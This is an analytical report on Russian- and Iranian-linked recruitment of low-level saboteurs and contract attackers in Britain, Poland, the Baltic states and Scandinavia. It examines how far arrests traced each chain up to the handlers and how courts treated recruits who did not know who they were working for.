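Official sources disagree on how many accounts Earl was dealing with. The judge refers to two "profiles or handles", while Counter Terrorism Policing describes one account with two usernames. Sky News (2025) reported that the prosecutor, opening the trial, spoke of "two handles, 'Privet Bot' aka 'Lucky Strike'", which could mean either. The number of people involved is even less certain, since several people can share one account and one person can run several. Earl's barrister called Privet Bot a chatbot, and headlines repeated it, but the label fits only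 the automatic menus that OCCRP's reporters encountered first.

The handler kept using the name Privet Bot after losing Earl. Grey Zone advertised the account again on 7 July 2024, almost three months after police seized Earl's phone, and the account replied to OCCRP's reporters that month. British police had held Earl's messages since April 2024, but the public learned of the account's link to Leyton only at the trial in June 2025. According to Edwards, the account was defunct by the time of the sentencing.

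A careful intelligence officer would presumably have stopped using a username once it was on a prisoner's phone. The handler may not have known about the arrest, although Evans had read about it online. More likely, the handler saw little danger in British police knowing a name already in advertisements to half a million people.

### How the court could name Wagner

The judge found that Wagner commissioned the fire, and she could do so without knowing who typed the messages. The "foreign power condition" in the National Security Act 2023 requires only that the conduct was for or on behalf of a foreign power and that the defendant knew that or ought reasonably to have known it, so it can be met without naming an officer or a recruiter.

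The evidence still had to connect the handles to Wagner, and Wagner to the Russian state. Earl's own belief would not be enough to establish the first link, but the advertisements for Privet Bot on Grey Zone, which the judge described as Wagner's mouthpiece since at least 2022, are much better evidence. An impostor could have copied Wagner's language but would have struggled to get Grey Zone to advertise the bot. The choice of targets also supports this link, since few ordinary criminals would want to burn aid for Ukraine and send a dissident to a Russian prison.

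For the second link, the prosecution called an expert witness on Wagner's position after its failed mutiny of June 2023. According to Sky News, the prosecutor told the jury that Wagner's activities, including sabotage, had been under the Russian government's direct command since then. The judge adopted that view.

Nobody in court disputed that Wagner was behind the account. Earl had pleaded guilty to preparing the Mayfair attacks for a foreign power, and Reeves to agreeing to take money from a foreign intelligence service. The link to Wagner even suited Earl's defence. His barrister told the court that Privet Bot had acted for Wagner "as a proxy for the Russian Federation" and had used a vulnerable young man, according to *Ringleader behind arson attack and kidnap plot was 'groomed' by Russian chatbot* (Gardham, 2025). The jury could convict the arsonists without deciding who the client was,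 because motive is not an element of aggravated arson. Russia, which denies involvement, was not a party to the case.

A court therefore made the finding on good evidence, but no opposing lawyer tested it. The finding also covers only the organisation. Earl denied a separate charge of assisting a foreign intelligence service, and the judge left it on file, so no court has decided whether his instructions came from the GRU or another service. The arrest still led to a client, whom Earl's messages and public advertisements together identified, but they did not show who or where the handler was.

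### Missing messages, and the search for a name

Much of what Earl and Evans wrote to each other is gone. Earl, whom the judge called "forensically aware", told Evans to delete messages too. They used Apple's iMessage until the day of the fire, then Snapchat and Signal. Evans got rid of his phone after Earl's arrest. Under cross-examination, he admitted he had realised by then that it held material that could help a terrorism investigation.

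That phone would have shown more about Earl and Evans but probably little about the handler, since Evans is not known to have dealt with Wagner directly. The gaps in Earl's own chats with Wagner matter more. In one exchange from April 2024 that Gardham describes, Earl's replies had been deleted. Privet Bot's messages, which are more useful for identifying the handler, survived, including a line congratulating Earl on realising so early that he was "a WARRIOR".

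A complete record might have added a payment detail or another username. A real name is less likely, because nothing suggests that Earl ever learned one. If he could have named a Wagner recruiter, he could have offered the name in return for a shorter sentence, but the judge mentions no such help among the points in his favour. This is only weak evidence that he had no name to give, since English courts can keep a defendant's cooperation confidential.

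In mitigation, Earl cited his youth, guilty pleas, clean record and unhappy childhood. The judge rejected the claim that Privet Bot had groomed him and said his main motive was "simple and ugly greed". She sentenced him to nine years in custody for the arson, six for preparing the Mayfair attacks and two for the cocaine, to be served one after another. He and Reeves were the first people convicted under the 2023 Act.

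The judge said of the whole operation that "no Russian national was exposed to discovery or capture". As of early December 2026, no known public record or press report identifies whoever is behind Privet Bot and Lucky Strike, or shows charges against them.

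## Co-recruits: the sabotage cells in Poland and the Baltic states

Police found the men working under Dylan Earl, and most of them were friends or neighbours. The cells in Poland and the Baltic states are a better test of how much recruits can reveal about each other, because their members had more varied ties. Some were old friends, some met on a job their handler had arranged, and some worked alone.

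### The "Andrii" ring

In February 2022, Maksym Leha, a 22-year-old Ukrainian who had recently moved to Warsaw, saw a Telegram advertisement that read "Draw hashtags and earn money". He clicked on it and became a leading member of a ring that spied on aid routes to Ukraine and planned to derail a train. NGL.media's *Puppets from the Telegram* (2024), a joint investigation by Ukrainian, Polish, Latvian and Estonian reporters, reconstructs how the ring grew and quotes what some members told investigators.

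The man who recruited Leha called himself Andrii. He assigned the tasks, paid for them and introduced members to each other, though a handler worried about arrests would have kept them apart. He paired Leha with 19-year-old Artem Averba, and the two worked together and recruited others, mostly friends and acquaintances but also strangers from Telegram job groups. A 44-year-old veteran of the fighting in eastern Ukraine joined through a friend from home and then wrote to Andrii directly. The veteran's first job was to paint seven anti-war slogans for $50 each, and Andrii paid him in bitcoin through Leha.

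A 16-year-old who went by "Barbados" also took orders directly from Andrii. He met Artur Melnyk, another Ukrainian teenager, in a Telegram dating chat, and they became friends. Barbados offered Melnyk $20 for each person Melnyk sent him, and Melnyk sent about 50. Barbados then paid him $200 to buy video cameras and bring them to Warsaw. Melnyk handed cameras to Leha, a stranger to him, who was wearing a black hoodie. The two travelled to Rzeszów, the main hub for Western military aid, and put up a camera near the airport.

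Police found that camera, and the press reported it. In March 2023 Barbados phoned Melnyk and told him to delete all his Telegram messages immediately. Melnyk did so, but officers of the Internal Security Agency (ABW) came to his flat the same evening. NGL does not explain how officers traced the ring's members from the camera. The Gaze's *Poland Convicts 14 Members of Russian Spy Network* says officers caught nine suspects that month and seven more later, for a total of 16.

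Deleting the messages did little to protect Barbados. Melnyk had ridden scooters and eaten out with him, and told investigators about Barbados's money and his rented flat in a modern high-rise. Melnyk could not give similar details about Andrii.

All 16 defendants confessed at first, according to Notes from Poland (2023), an English-language news site, but two withdrew their guilty pleas. On 19 December 2023 a court in Lublin convicted the other 14 of espionage. RFE/RL's *Polish Court Convicts 14 Foreigners Of Spying For Russia* lists them as 11 Ukrainians, two Belarusians and a Russian ice hockey player. Their sentences ranged from 13 months to six years, according to The Moscow Times' *Poland Finds 14 Foreigners Guilty of Spying for Russia* (2023). The judge found that only some of them had acted as part of an organised criminal group, which fits NGL's description of a committed core surrounded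 by people doing odd jobs.

PAP's *Ukrainian and Belarusian sentenced in Russian spy case* reports that the same court convicted two more men, Uladzislau P. and Maksym L. They are presumably the two who had withdrawn their pleas, which would bring the total to 16 convictions. If Maksym L. is Leha, NGL is wrong that Leha received his six-year sentence with the others in December 2023.

Nobody had identified Andrii when NGL published its investigation in July 2024, 16 months after the first arrests. The recruits who had dealt with him, several of them directly, probably did not know who he was. Loyalty or fear is a less likely explanation, because every one of them would have had to withhold his identity. If none of them knew it, arresting more of them did little to help police identify him, since every phone led to the same Telegram contact.

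The members also did not all know each other. Polish intelligence services thought that the network might have included more than ten other, unidentified people. NGL estimates that the ring completed at least 500 tasks, and Melnyk alone had passed on about 50 candidates, some of whom may have painted one wall and never met another member. Three of the 16, including Melnyk and the veteran, disappeared after the authorities let them stay free on a promise to attend court.

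### Two jobs for "Green": Tallinn and Lielvārde

Sergejs Hodonovičs, a 21-year-old Latvian, was looking for marijuana in Telegram chats when he came across someone called "Green", who offered him money to go to Estonia and spray-paint a wall. In April 2022 he took the bus to Tallinn. On the way he learned through Telegram that his partner was on the same bus. He looked around and saw a short teenager, whom he called "Maliuk" ("little one"). Maliuk had brought the paint and received the wording on his own phone.

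They repeatedly painted "Killnet hacked you", a reference to a Russian-speaking hacker group, along 190 metres of wall around the complex that houses NATO's cyber defence centre. They sent Green a photo and went home with €400. A city camera had recorded a taxi picking up two young men, but Estonian police did not know who they were.

After working with his partner for a night, Hodonovičs could describe the man's height and recall that he spoke Russian and had location tracking switched on. He could not give a name in the interrogation that NGL describes. His description is thin compared with Melnyk's account of Barbados, but it is better than a username because it is of a real person whom other witnesses or cameras might also have seen. Latvian authorities identified Maliuk as Ivans Tarabanovs, but NGL does not say how.

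Hodonovičs had no partner who could give him away on his next job, photographing the Lielvārde military airfield in Latvia, but he left evidence himself. Telegram was automatically deleting his instructions, so he copied them onto a sheet of paper headed "Mission, Lielvarde military airfield", which he dropped in a nearby village. A woman found it in her driveway and gave it to her son-in-law, who was in the military. The sheet also listed his expenses, including a rented Canon camera, and the rental company had kept a copy of his identity document.

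Latvian investigators then got further up the chain than the Poles had with 16 detainees. They identified Green as a man named Gleb, who had previously recruited people to launder money and had earned €100 for sending Hodonovičs to Tallinn. Gleb did not know the client. Investigators also traced the payments for the airfield photographs to a man named Timur, who had lent his bank card to Martins Griķis, 20, a fellow student at a naval school. Griķis found recruits, checked their reliability, converted cryptocurrency into euros and paid them.

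Griķis took his orders from "Alexander", whom he had spoken to by phone but never met. He told investigators that Alexander was often drunk and had once confessed that his name was Vadym and that he was a 25-year-old cook from Dnipro in Ukraine. Any of those details could be invented. Alexander could identify Griķis much more easily, because Griķis had sent him a copy of his passport.

According to NGL.media, Griķis received a three-year prison term in Latvia, and Hodonovičs received one that was four months shorter. Both had confessed to spying for Russian intelligence. Latvia's security service says Alexander has ties to the GRU, but NGL found nothing in the Latvian investigation files to confirm this.

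Intermediaries like Gleb and Griķis are supposed to protect the client, but police can find an intermediary who lives in the country where the recruits are arrested. Griķis was especially exposed, because anyone who converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money for recruits needs a bank account. Andrii's ring had a similar paymaster, Leha, but NGL does not report that police traced anyone through his payments.

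Estonia has arrested larger numbers of people. By July 2024 its security service, Kapo, had detained 13 people that year over vandalised memorials and damage to cars belonging to the interior minister and a journalist. Meduza's *We need eyes and ears* reports that the authorities had charged more than a dozen people with carrying out orders from Russian operatives. The number alone does not show whether the detainees knew each other or whether one arrest led to the next.

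### Warsaw and Vilnius, May 2024

On 8 May 2024 two young men hid a device with a timer in the IKEA store in Vilnius, and it started a fire overnight that caused nearly €500,000 of damage. Four days later a fire destroyed Marywilska 44, a Warsaw shopping centre with about 1,400 shops and service points. On 13 May, Lithuanian police detained Daniil Bardadim, a 17-year-old Ukrainian, near the town of Panevėžys. LRT's *Lawyer seeks exemption from criminal liability for Ikea Vilnius arson suspect* (2025) reports that police believed he was going to Riga to carry out another attack.

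Lithuanian prosecutors say Bardadim's part began that spring in Warsaw, where he and another person met and agreed to burn shopping centres in Lithuania and Latvia for €10,000. Ukrinform's *Russian sabotage* identifies the other person as a Ukrainian whom Polish prosecutors call Oleksandr H. It says police caught both on the same bus on 13 May, but LRT reports that the second suspect was arrested in Poland.

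Accounts also differ on whether Bardadim was paid. According to prosecutors quoted in Meduza's *Lithuanian authorities say Russian intelligence organized arson attack on Vilnius IKEA warehouse* (2025), he filmed the fire, returned to Warsaw and received a BMW. A Polskie Radio report that predates the outlet's *Poland files charges over Russian-linked arson campaign targeting retail stores* (2026) cites the Russian outlet Mediazona as saying that he never got the car or the money. If he did get a car, it could have been a better lead than a cryptocurrency payment, because somebody probably had to hand it over and it would have had papers and a previous owner.

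### What Bardadim could say

Bardadim cooperated, and his lawyer asked the court to consider a rule that can exempt defendants from liability if they confess to belonging to an organised criminal group and help to expose it. The court did not exempt him, but on 24 November 2025 it sentenced him to three years and four months, less than the four years the prosecutor had requested. Polskie Radio reports that the court reduced the sentence because he had cooperated. He is one of the few recruits in these cases whom a court is known to have rewarded for helping.

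LRT's *Man sentenced in Lithuania over attack on behalf of Russian intelligence* (2025) reports convictions for the IKEA attack, an attempted attack in Šiauliai, possessing explosives, training, and travelling to commit terrorism. According to the article, prosecutors said Russian intelligence was behind the IKEA fire. As LRT describes them, none of the offences depends on who commissioned the attacks.

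LRT does not report what Bardadim told investigators. If the Polish charges are right, he could have described Oleksandr H., accused of building and planting the device with him, and perhaps Vitalii K., accused of arranging transport. After the fire, Bardadim also collected more explosives, which according to *Crossing NATO Lines* came from a Lithuanian man who also helped move the incendiary parcels of July 2024. It is unclear whether Bardadim had met this man, since recruits sometimes collect such materials from a hiding place.

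Polish prosecutors name two men above the recruits who gave the orders for Vilnius. Notes from Poland (2025) reports that Oleksandr Varyvoda was in Russia and remains there, while Serhii Chalyi, the group's alleged leader, was in Poland. Prosecutors have not explained how they identified either man, so the names cannot be credited to Bardadim or anyone else in custody. But a leader living in Warsaw is much easier to identify than Andrii, because recruits can meet him, drive him around and find him somewhere to stay.

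In September 2025 a Warsaw court convicted three Ukrainians of belonging to the group. Two of them, Serhii R. and Pavlo T., had also helped Chalyi flee by arranging transport, plane tickets and accommodation. *Poland sentences three Ukrainians for arson amid Russian sabotage crackdown* (Wlodarczak-Semczuk, 2025) reports that they were sentenced to two and a half years and five and a half years respectively, and the third man, Vladyslav Y., to 16 months, all open to appeal. Accomplices who know each other can lead police from one to the next, but they can also help each other escape. Chalyi is still at large, and Barbados's phone call to Melnyk could have done similar damage if it had come a few days earlier.

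None of the three was charged with sabotage for a foreign intelligence service. Myrcha (2025), a deputy justice minister, confirmed this in reply to questions in parliament, but said prosecutors believed the evidence showed that the perpetrators had acted for Russian intelligence. The verdict therefore establishes the group's existence and purpose, but the claim that it acted for Russian intelligence still rests on the prosecutors' view.

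### The missing arsonist at Marywilska

Investigators have not publicly identified the person who set fire to Marywilska 44 in Warsaw. *Three men face trial in Poland over alleged Russia‑linked arson attacks* (Koper, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a spokesman for the prosecutors said they had identified neither "the direct perpetrator" nor "the direct ordering party". Prosecutors have, however, named two alleged leaders of the group. This is almost the opposite of Leyton, where police caught the arsonists but could not name the handler.

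The government had sounded much more confident a year earlier. ABW's *Wspólne oświadczenie Ministra Sprawiedliwości Prokuratora Generalnego i Ministra*, a joint statement by Polish ministers, said that an identified person in Russia had directed the perpetrators, that some were in custody, and that investigators had identified the rest. By then, investigators had spent 121 days examining the ruins and had questioned more than 70 witnesses. Poland closed Russia's consulate in Kraków over the fire, and the Kremlin called the accusation "absolutely baseless". The ministers may have used "perpetrators" for everyone involved, including those who filmed or helped, or the evidence about the arsonist may have been weaker than they thought.

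Flis and colleagues call Bardadim the perpetrator of both fires, but Polish prosecutors accuse him of less. Notes from Poland's 2026 article *Four go on trial in Warsaw over arson attacks carried out on Russian orders* reports their allegation that a handler in Russia told "Daniil B." (Polish privacy law keeps his surname out of the press) to go to Marywilska that night and film the fire and the emergency services. The prosecutors' version is safer to rely on, because they would have good reason to charge him with lighting the fire if they could prove it.

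It would also explain why a detainee's cooperation did not solve the case. Someone sent to film a fire needs to know where and when to stand, but not who is lighting it. The handler may have kept the cameraman and the arsonist apart, either to protect the arsonist or because separate instructions were simpler. In Vilnius, by contrast, two people planned and carried out the attack together, and prosecutors have named both.

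Bardadim may also have known more than he said. He was helping Lithuanian prosecutors with a Lithuanian case, and he still faced a possible life sentence in Poland. The Polish proceedings are unlikely to show publicly whether he held anything back. Lithuania had not handed him over when the main trial opened on 12 October 2026, so the court separated his case, and he first appeared on 5 November. Super Express' *Daniil B. doprowadzony do sądu. Kolejna rozprawa w sprawie podpalenia Marywilskiej 44* reports that the judges had already closed the hearings to protect an important state interest. The other four defendants have also given their accounts behind closed doors.

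Journalists have separately linked a coordinator to both the Warsaw and the Vilnius fires through the investigation of the 2024 parcels.

### Where the arrests stopped

| Cell | People | Who knew whom | How far arrests spread | Where they stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Andrii" ring, Poland | 16 defendants, perhaps over ten more | Friends, and members whom Andrii introduced | To all 16 within months | At Andrii, a name on Telegram |
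| Tallinn graffiti | 2 painters, sent by Green | The painters met on the bus | To both painters and to Green | At a client Green did not know |
| Lielvārde airfield | 1 recruit and 2 intermediaries | The recruit worked alone | Up to the paymaster, through bank payments | At "Alexander", a voice on the phone |
| Vilnius and Warsaw fires | At least 9, according to prosecutors | The Vilnius pair met in Warsaw, and helpers knew the alleged leader | To 7 people, in two countries | At two named fugitives and an unknown arsonist |

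The size of a cell is a poor guide to how far up the chain police can get. Polish police arrested sixteen people but got no higher than a Telegram name, while in Latvia one dropped sheet of paper led police to two intermediaries. Investigators got further when somebody above the recruits lived within reach of European police or handled money through a bank. Four cases are too few to establish a general pattern, especially as police tend to publicise their successes.

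Recruits' knowledge of each other follows a more regular pattern. Those who were friends or did a job together could usually describe each other, and nearly all the known gaps concern people the handler had dealt with separately. This fits the earlier model, in which R can be high for co-recruits and close to zero for the people above them.

As far as the public record shows, later Polish cases fit this pattern. In January and May 2024 ABW arrested Poles, Ukrainians and Belarusians over fires in Gdańsk, Gdynia and Marki, near Warsaw. ABW's *Kolejne zatrzymanie w śledztwie dotyczącym podpaleń* announced another arrest in the same investigation, and its *Akt oskarżenia w sprawie działań dywersyjnych na rzecz obcego wywiadu* (2025) records that prosecutors indicted six more suspects in August 2025. One man in that case, a Belarusian named Stepan K., is also a defendant in the Marywilska trial,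 accused of burning an OBI hardware store in Warsaw in April 2024. The two groups therefore shared at least one alleged member, though he may not have known that he connected them.

After the attacks on Polish railways in November 2025, prosecutors charged two Ukrainians with the sabotage. According to Prokuratura Krajowa's *Aktualności Prokuratury Krajowej*, they accused another man of helping the pair scout the area. Such a helper may be able to describe the people he helped without knowing who hired them.

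Other recent defendants were indicted alone. In July 2026 prosecutors indicted Illia K., an 18-year-old Ukrainian accused of sabotage tasks meant to stir up tension between Poles and Ukrainians, according to ABW's *Akt oskarżenia w sprawie działań dywersyjnych na rzecz obcego wywiadu* (2026). Two weeks later, in a separate case, they indicted Vitalij S., a Belarusian accused of preparing an arson attack, according to ABW's *Obywatel Białorusi oskarżony o planowanie aktu dywersji na zlecenie obcego wywiadu* (2026). Either man may have had accomplices who were not named in his indictment, but if he worked alone, he had nobody to identify except the handler, and investigators had only his contact with the handler to work from.

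## Recruits who did not know who they were working for

A recruit who worked alone can tell police only about the handler and the job, and may be wrong about both, because most of what the recruit knows came from the handler. Arrested recruits often say they didn't know what they were involved in, which can mean four different things.

Some recruits don't know who the client is. Some don't know the purpose of the job, such as why anyone would want a particular warehouse to burn. Others don't know what the job involves, like a courier who expects to carry drugs and finds a gun. In false-flag recruitment, the handler deceives the recruit about who the client is. A recruit may be ignorant in several of these ways, and can learn part of the truth halfway through the job.

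### An unknown client or an unexplained target

Serhiy S., a 51-year-old who had fled Ukraine after the Russian invasion, knew that the job was arson. ABW, the Polish security agency, detained him in January 2024 on suspicion of planning to burn several buildings in Wrocław. The buildings included a paint factory close to a fuel warehouse belonging to the state oil company Orlen, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland jails Ukrainian for eight years for preparing sabotage* (2025). The Week's *The secret lives of Russian saboteurs* reports that someone on Telegram had asked him to photograph shopping centres and industrial estates. He was to set fire to a building for $4,000 once they had agreed on a suitable one.

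Serhiy S. admitted agreeing to commit arson for an unknown party he had met online, according to RFE/RL. In February 2025 a court in Wrocław sentenced him to eight years, open to appeal, for belonging to an international criminal group and planning sabotage for foreign intelligence services. The verdict establishes who the plan served, but Notes from Poland reports no finding that he knew this. The camera footage and phone records it lists as evidence put him near the factory but don't show who he was working for.

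The men who burned the Leyton warehouse didn't know why it was a target. Jake Reeves, who passed the job on, told a probation officer that someone online had described the target as a "bad person".

Roman Lavrynovych, a 21-year-old Ukrainian builder living in London, did not know who he was working for or the purpose of his attacks. In May 2025 he burned a car in north London, then set fires at the front doors of two houses with people asleep inside. The car had belonged to Keir Starmer, the prime minister at the time, who still owned one of the houses. In the Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks R v Lavrynovych Ors* (2026), the judge found that Lavrynovych "neither knew nor cared" whose car it was. He took his orders from a man he had never met and had saved in his phone as "EL Money". He told the court that he didn't know who Starmer was, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainian man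 found guilty of setting UK PM Starmer's property on fire* (2026).

Lavrynovych had not asked whose car it was or why anyone wanted it burned. A recruit who never asks may have as little to tell police as one whose handler lied, though a court may judge the two differently. The BBC has since traced the fires to a wider Russian campaign of sabotage and disinformation. But Stezhensky's *BBC links Russia to sabotage plot* reports that British police said they had not proved the handler's identity or found evidence of state backing.

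### Not knowing what the job is

One night in May 2024, a 15-year-old boy slipped out of his home in Västerås, 60 miles west of Stockholm, and got into an Uber that someone else had ordered. According to CNN's *Iran's shadow war with Israel is ensnaring Swedish teens, security services say*, he expected to finish the job before daybreak, well ahead of a national maths exam. He had a gun in his jacket when police later stopped his taxi on its way to the Israeli embassy in Stockholm.

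According to a report on the verdict in The Local, an English-language Swedish news site, the boy told the Nacka district court that his instructions were to pick something up in the suburb of Tyresö and deliver it. He expected drugs, but learned on the way to the pick-up that it would be a gun. He said he learned about the embassy only when he got into the taxi a woman had ordered for him. He felt tricked but carried on. The court gave him 11 months of juvenile supervision.

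By his own account, he had learned about the gun and the destination before police stopped him, but he may never have known who the client was. Swedish prosecutors said the young suspects in the embassy attacks seemed not to know who had ultimately ordered the attacks, according to the European Jewish Congress's *CNN Investigation has revealed that Iran is allegedly using criminal gangs*.

The link to Iran comes from the Swedish Security Service. Two weeks after the boy's arrest, its *Iran is using criminal networks in Sweden* (2024) said that the Iranian regime was using Swedish gangs as proxies for violence, without naming particular cases. The Forward's *Swedish teens who attacked Israeli embassy caught in Iranian terrorism plot* reports that the service tied the boy's journey, and a shooting near the Israeli embassy the following night, to Iran. The Iranian embassy called the accusations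 "fake and propagandistic". The Nacka court left open whether Iran was involved, and noted that nobody had investigated what was meant to happen at the Israeli embassy.

Adults can know just as little. Petro Pochynok, 35, agreed to help Lavrynovych on the night of the car fire, but the judge found that he did not know what he would be helping with, and the jury acquitted him of conspiracy. Couriers in the 2024 parcel plot said they thought they were carrying massage pillows.

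### A cause invented by the handler

False-flag recruitment lets a client use people who would refuse to work for it knowingly. Someone who would never burn a building for Russia might do it for a movement at home, and if police arrest them, they will name that movement. Recruiting this way in person takes an officer who can pass as a member, but online a channel with the right slogans may be enough.

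Lavrynovych's handler gave him small jobs before the arson, including putting up posters around London for a far-right movement called Direct Action. Babel's *Arson attacks on British Prime Minister Starmer's property* summarises a Financial Times investigation which found that people from Russia effectively ran the movement. Direct Action called for attacks on mosques and police cars and offered money for violence. Anyone who took that money would have had good reason to think they were working for a British far-right group.

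It is doubtful that this deception fooled Lavrynovych. He put up the posters, but the judge found that he knew nothing of the cause behind the fires. Russian handlers made a clearer attempt to plant a false motive when they offered a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group and pretended that people of colour lived in the target house. In both cases the handlers invented a cause rather than claiming to act for another country.

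Handlers can deceive the public in a similar way. RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing* describes a perpetrator who, before the attack, had written a social media post that presented the damage as local anger at the municipality's support for Ukraine. Hiring Ukrainians can also mislead the public without a lie, because an attack by a Ukrainian looks like a Ukrainian crime.

### Why so many of the recruits are Ukrainian

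The RUSI paper, by Kinga Redlowska, Marta Popyk and Tom Keatinge, lists "Ukrainians unaware of the true nature of their tasks" among the kinds of people who carry out sabotage. It is based mainly on a workshop that RUSI and the Polish Institute of International Affairs held in Warsaw in November 2025 for law enforcement officials, academics, investigative journalists and policy experts. It doesn't attribute views to individual participants. The paper also draws on open sources and interviews with companies that trace cryptocurrency payments, and it notes gaps in the financial data and uncertainty about attribution.

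Workshop participants said that many of the people detained in Poland on sabotage-related charges between 2023 and 2025 were Ukrainian, and interpreted this as a deliberate Russian strategy to turn the Polish public against Ukrainian migrants. Ukrainians, Russians, Moldovans and Bulgarians are heavily overrepresented in Schuurman's (2026) dataset of 145 low-level agents across Europe, which supports the participants' claim about nationality.

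A simpler explanation is that Ukrainians are easy for Russian-speaking handlers to hire. A former Polish intelligence officer told RUSI that money was the main motive in about 95 percent of recruitment cases in Poland. A workshop participant said Ukrainians are often offered about a tenth of what recruits in Western Europe get, so a handler who cared only about cost would choose them too. Moscow may well recruit them for both reasons, and the nationality of those arrested can't show which matters more.

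The evidence that these recruits were unaware is weaker. RUSI gives no figure for how many were, and it interviewed payment analysts, who can see where money went but not what the recipient believed. Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian lawmaker and colonel in the country's security service, told RFE/RL that such recruits "may not even have known which country they were working for". He was commenting on three Ukrainians German prosecutors had just charged, and a Ukrainian official has an obvious reason to prefer that explanation. By the GLOBSEC and ICCT count, more than half of known perpetrators knew who they were working for.

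### Testing a claim of ignorance

A defendant usually gains by claiming ignorance, so the claim alone is weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 arrested recruits didn't know who the client was, and all 50 say so. If 40 of the other 50 make the same claim, it is true in 50 of 90 cases, or 56 percent, which is barely higher than the 50 percent of all arrested recruits who didn't know.

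Messages from before the arrest are better evidence than statements made after it, because neither side was writing for a court. According to The Insider, the handler told Lavrynovych after the last fire that the house belonged to somebody "very high-ranking" and urged him to leave London. This supports Lavrynovych's claim that he didn't know whose house it was, since the handler had little reason to tell him if he already knew.

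Phone data can also undermine a recruit's claim of ignorance. The boy in Stockholm couldn't give the driver an address, and Bangkok Post's *Iran ‘hiring children to attack Israeli targets in Europe’*, citing police reports, says he had to phone someone for it. But he had looked up the route to the embassy, and the court concluded that he knew where he was going. His search shows that he knew the destination, but not that he knew who had sent him or what would happen when he arrived.

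Lavrynovych said he had believed that both houses were empty. The judge rejected this because only his own word supported it, and anyone looking around those streets would have seen that people lived there.

Serhiy S. instead claimed that he never meant to start the fire and was trying to cheat the person paying him. When officers arrested him he had firelighters, a juice bottle full of paraffin, a lighter and a face mask, according to The Week. The judge did not believe him. The paraffin makes his claim less plausible, although he might have needed it to take convincing photographs.

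Pay is harder to interpret. A fee far above the normal price of an errand should make a recruit suspect that the job is more than an errand. It is much weaker evidence of who the client is, because a drug gang or an insurance fraudster might pay as much for a fire as an intelligence service would. Low pay can also count in a defendant's favour. Stanislav Carpiuc, who put Pochynok in touch with Lavrynovych, was never promised more than £100, and the judge treated this as mitigation.

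Courts also look at what people did once they found out. At the car fire, Lavrynovych handed Pochynok his phone and asked him to film. Pochynok recorded two seconds, put the phone down and ran. Carpiuc gave police a largely true account of Pochynok's role when they interviewed him at Luton airport.

Reeves went on plotting with Dylan Earl after he learned that the client was Wagner. That shows he was willing to work for Wagner, but not that he knew who the client was before the fire. The judge sentenced him on the basis that he hadn't known.

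Courts often don't need to decide what a recruit knew. In the Crown Prosecution Service's *Two men convicted of arson attacks on north London properties* (2026), prosecutors say their case did not depend on a political motive or on whether the defendants knew of the link to the prime minister. RUSI finds that low-level recruits commonly face charges only for the visible offence, such as arson or vandalism.

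### How English law treats ignorance

After the Leyton trial, Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb had to decide whether an arson was more serious because Wagner had ordered it, even for men who didn't know that. Section 69 of the Sentencing Act 2020 makes a "terrorist connection" an aggravating factor. An offence has one if it is an act of terrorism, takes place in the course of one, or serves the purposes of terrorism.

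Prosecutors accepted that Reeves and the three men who went to the warehouse learned the purpose only afterwards. Reeves's barrister argued that the prosecution therefore had to prove a terrorist purpose for each man, and that Earl's knowledge could not make the others more culpable. The judge disagreed. She read section 69 as concerning the purpose of the offence, whether or not the person committing it knew that purpose.

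She gave the example of a burglar who steals a locked case for someone else without knowing what is in it. The harm is small if the case holds the cloakroom attendant's lunch, but the crime is much worse if it holds medicine for a gravely ill person. The burglar took that risk by agreeing to steal the case without knowing its contents.

The foreign power condition in section 31 of the National Security Act 2023 depends on what the defendant knew or ought reasonably to have known, which limits how far a recruit can benefit from not asking questions. Section 69A of the Sentencing Act also makes the condition an aggravating factor, but prosecutors relied on it only against Earl. The judge reasoned that Parliament had written a knowledge requirement into one provision but not the other.

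Reeves's barrister replied that section 69A expressly refers to knowledge only because purpose is not an element of offences under the 2023 Act. The judge rejected this because section 69A specifically excludes those offences.

Not knowing who they were working for still reduces recruits' sentences. The judge said the terrorist connection added only "moderate further aggravation" for the men at the warehouse, but she also passed special sentences that require them to serve their whole custodial terms for the arson. Lavrynovych, who set three fires, got seven years and will serve at most four years and eight months in custody.

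The far greater damage at Leyton explains part of the difference. Another part is that Earl's phone had revealed the client, whereas the judge in the Starmer case could refer only to "some unknown cause". The length of an ignorant recruit's sentence can therefore depend on what police discover about people he has never heard of. Two men with the same state of mind may be punished differently by luck, although this can be defended because the harm to the victims is real whatever the arsonist knew. Recruits also have a reason not to help identify the client, unless the credit for cooperating outweighs the risk that the court will find a terrorist connection.

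### When an honest answer is wrong

Interviewers naturally worry about lies, but a recruit can also mislead them while telling the truth.

| What the recruit lacks | What an honest recruit can give police | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The client | The orders, target and fee | The recruit may fill the gap with a guess |
| The purpose | Who did what at the scene | A political attack can look like a private feud |
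| The nature of the act | Pick-up points and people met | The recruit may leave out details that seemed unimportant |
| A true belief about the client | The handler's story | Police may investigate the wrong group |

A planted belief is the most dangerous of these, because the recruit does not realize he lacks information and may be completely confident. If detectives had asked Lavrynovych whom he had worked for, he could truthfully have mentioned the far-right movement whose posters he had put up, and an investigator who relied on that answer would have looked for British extremists.

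Several recruits who name the same client may all be repeating one lie if they dealt with the same handler. Their agreement is stronger evidence if each had a separate reason for the belief, such as a payment or a person they met.

It therefore helps to ask recruits who they think the client was and how they know. A tired detainee may use "he told me he was from Wagner" and "he was from Wagner" interchangeably, but the first is only evidence of what the handler said in his messages. That is useful even if the handler was lying, because the same story may turn up on another recruit's phone.

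## Brokers between client and recruit: contract violence by teenagers in Sweden and Denmark

Scandinavian gangs that sell shootings and bombings often divide each job among several people. One finds the recruit, another gives the orders, and others supply the gun and the car. The client never has to contact the teenager who carries out the attack. But dividing the job also gives police more people to look for, and some of them are teenagers from the recruit's own town.

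### From an order to an attack

Europol, the EU's police agency, calls this trade "violence as a service" and distinguishes four roles in it. Security Management's *Violence-as-a-Service Providers Increasingly Recruit Minors to Carry Out Harmful Acts* lists them as instigator, recruiter, enabler and perpetrator.

The instigator orders the attack and pays for it. A gang can act as the broker, taking the order and advertising it to potential recruits. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Teen ‘hitman’ guilty of UK murder plot* says that jobs for Foxtrot, a Swedish gang, appear in group chats on Snapchat, Telegram and Signal. A recruiter then finds somebody to accept. One Norwegian teenager received a message that read, "Is anyone up for murder for money?" Enablers arrange weapons, transport and payment, and the perpetrator, usually the only one of them at the scene, carries out the attack.

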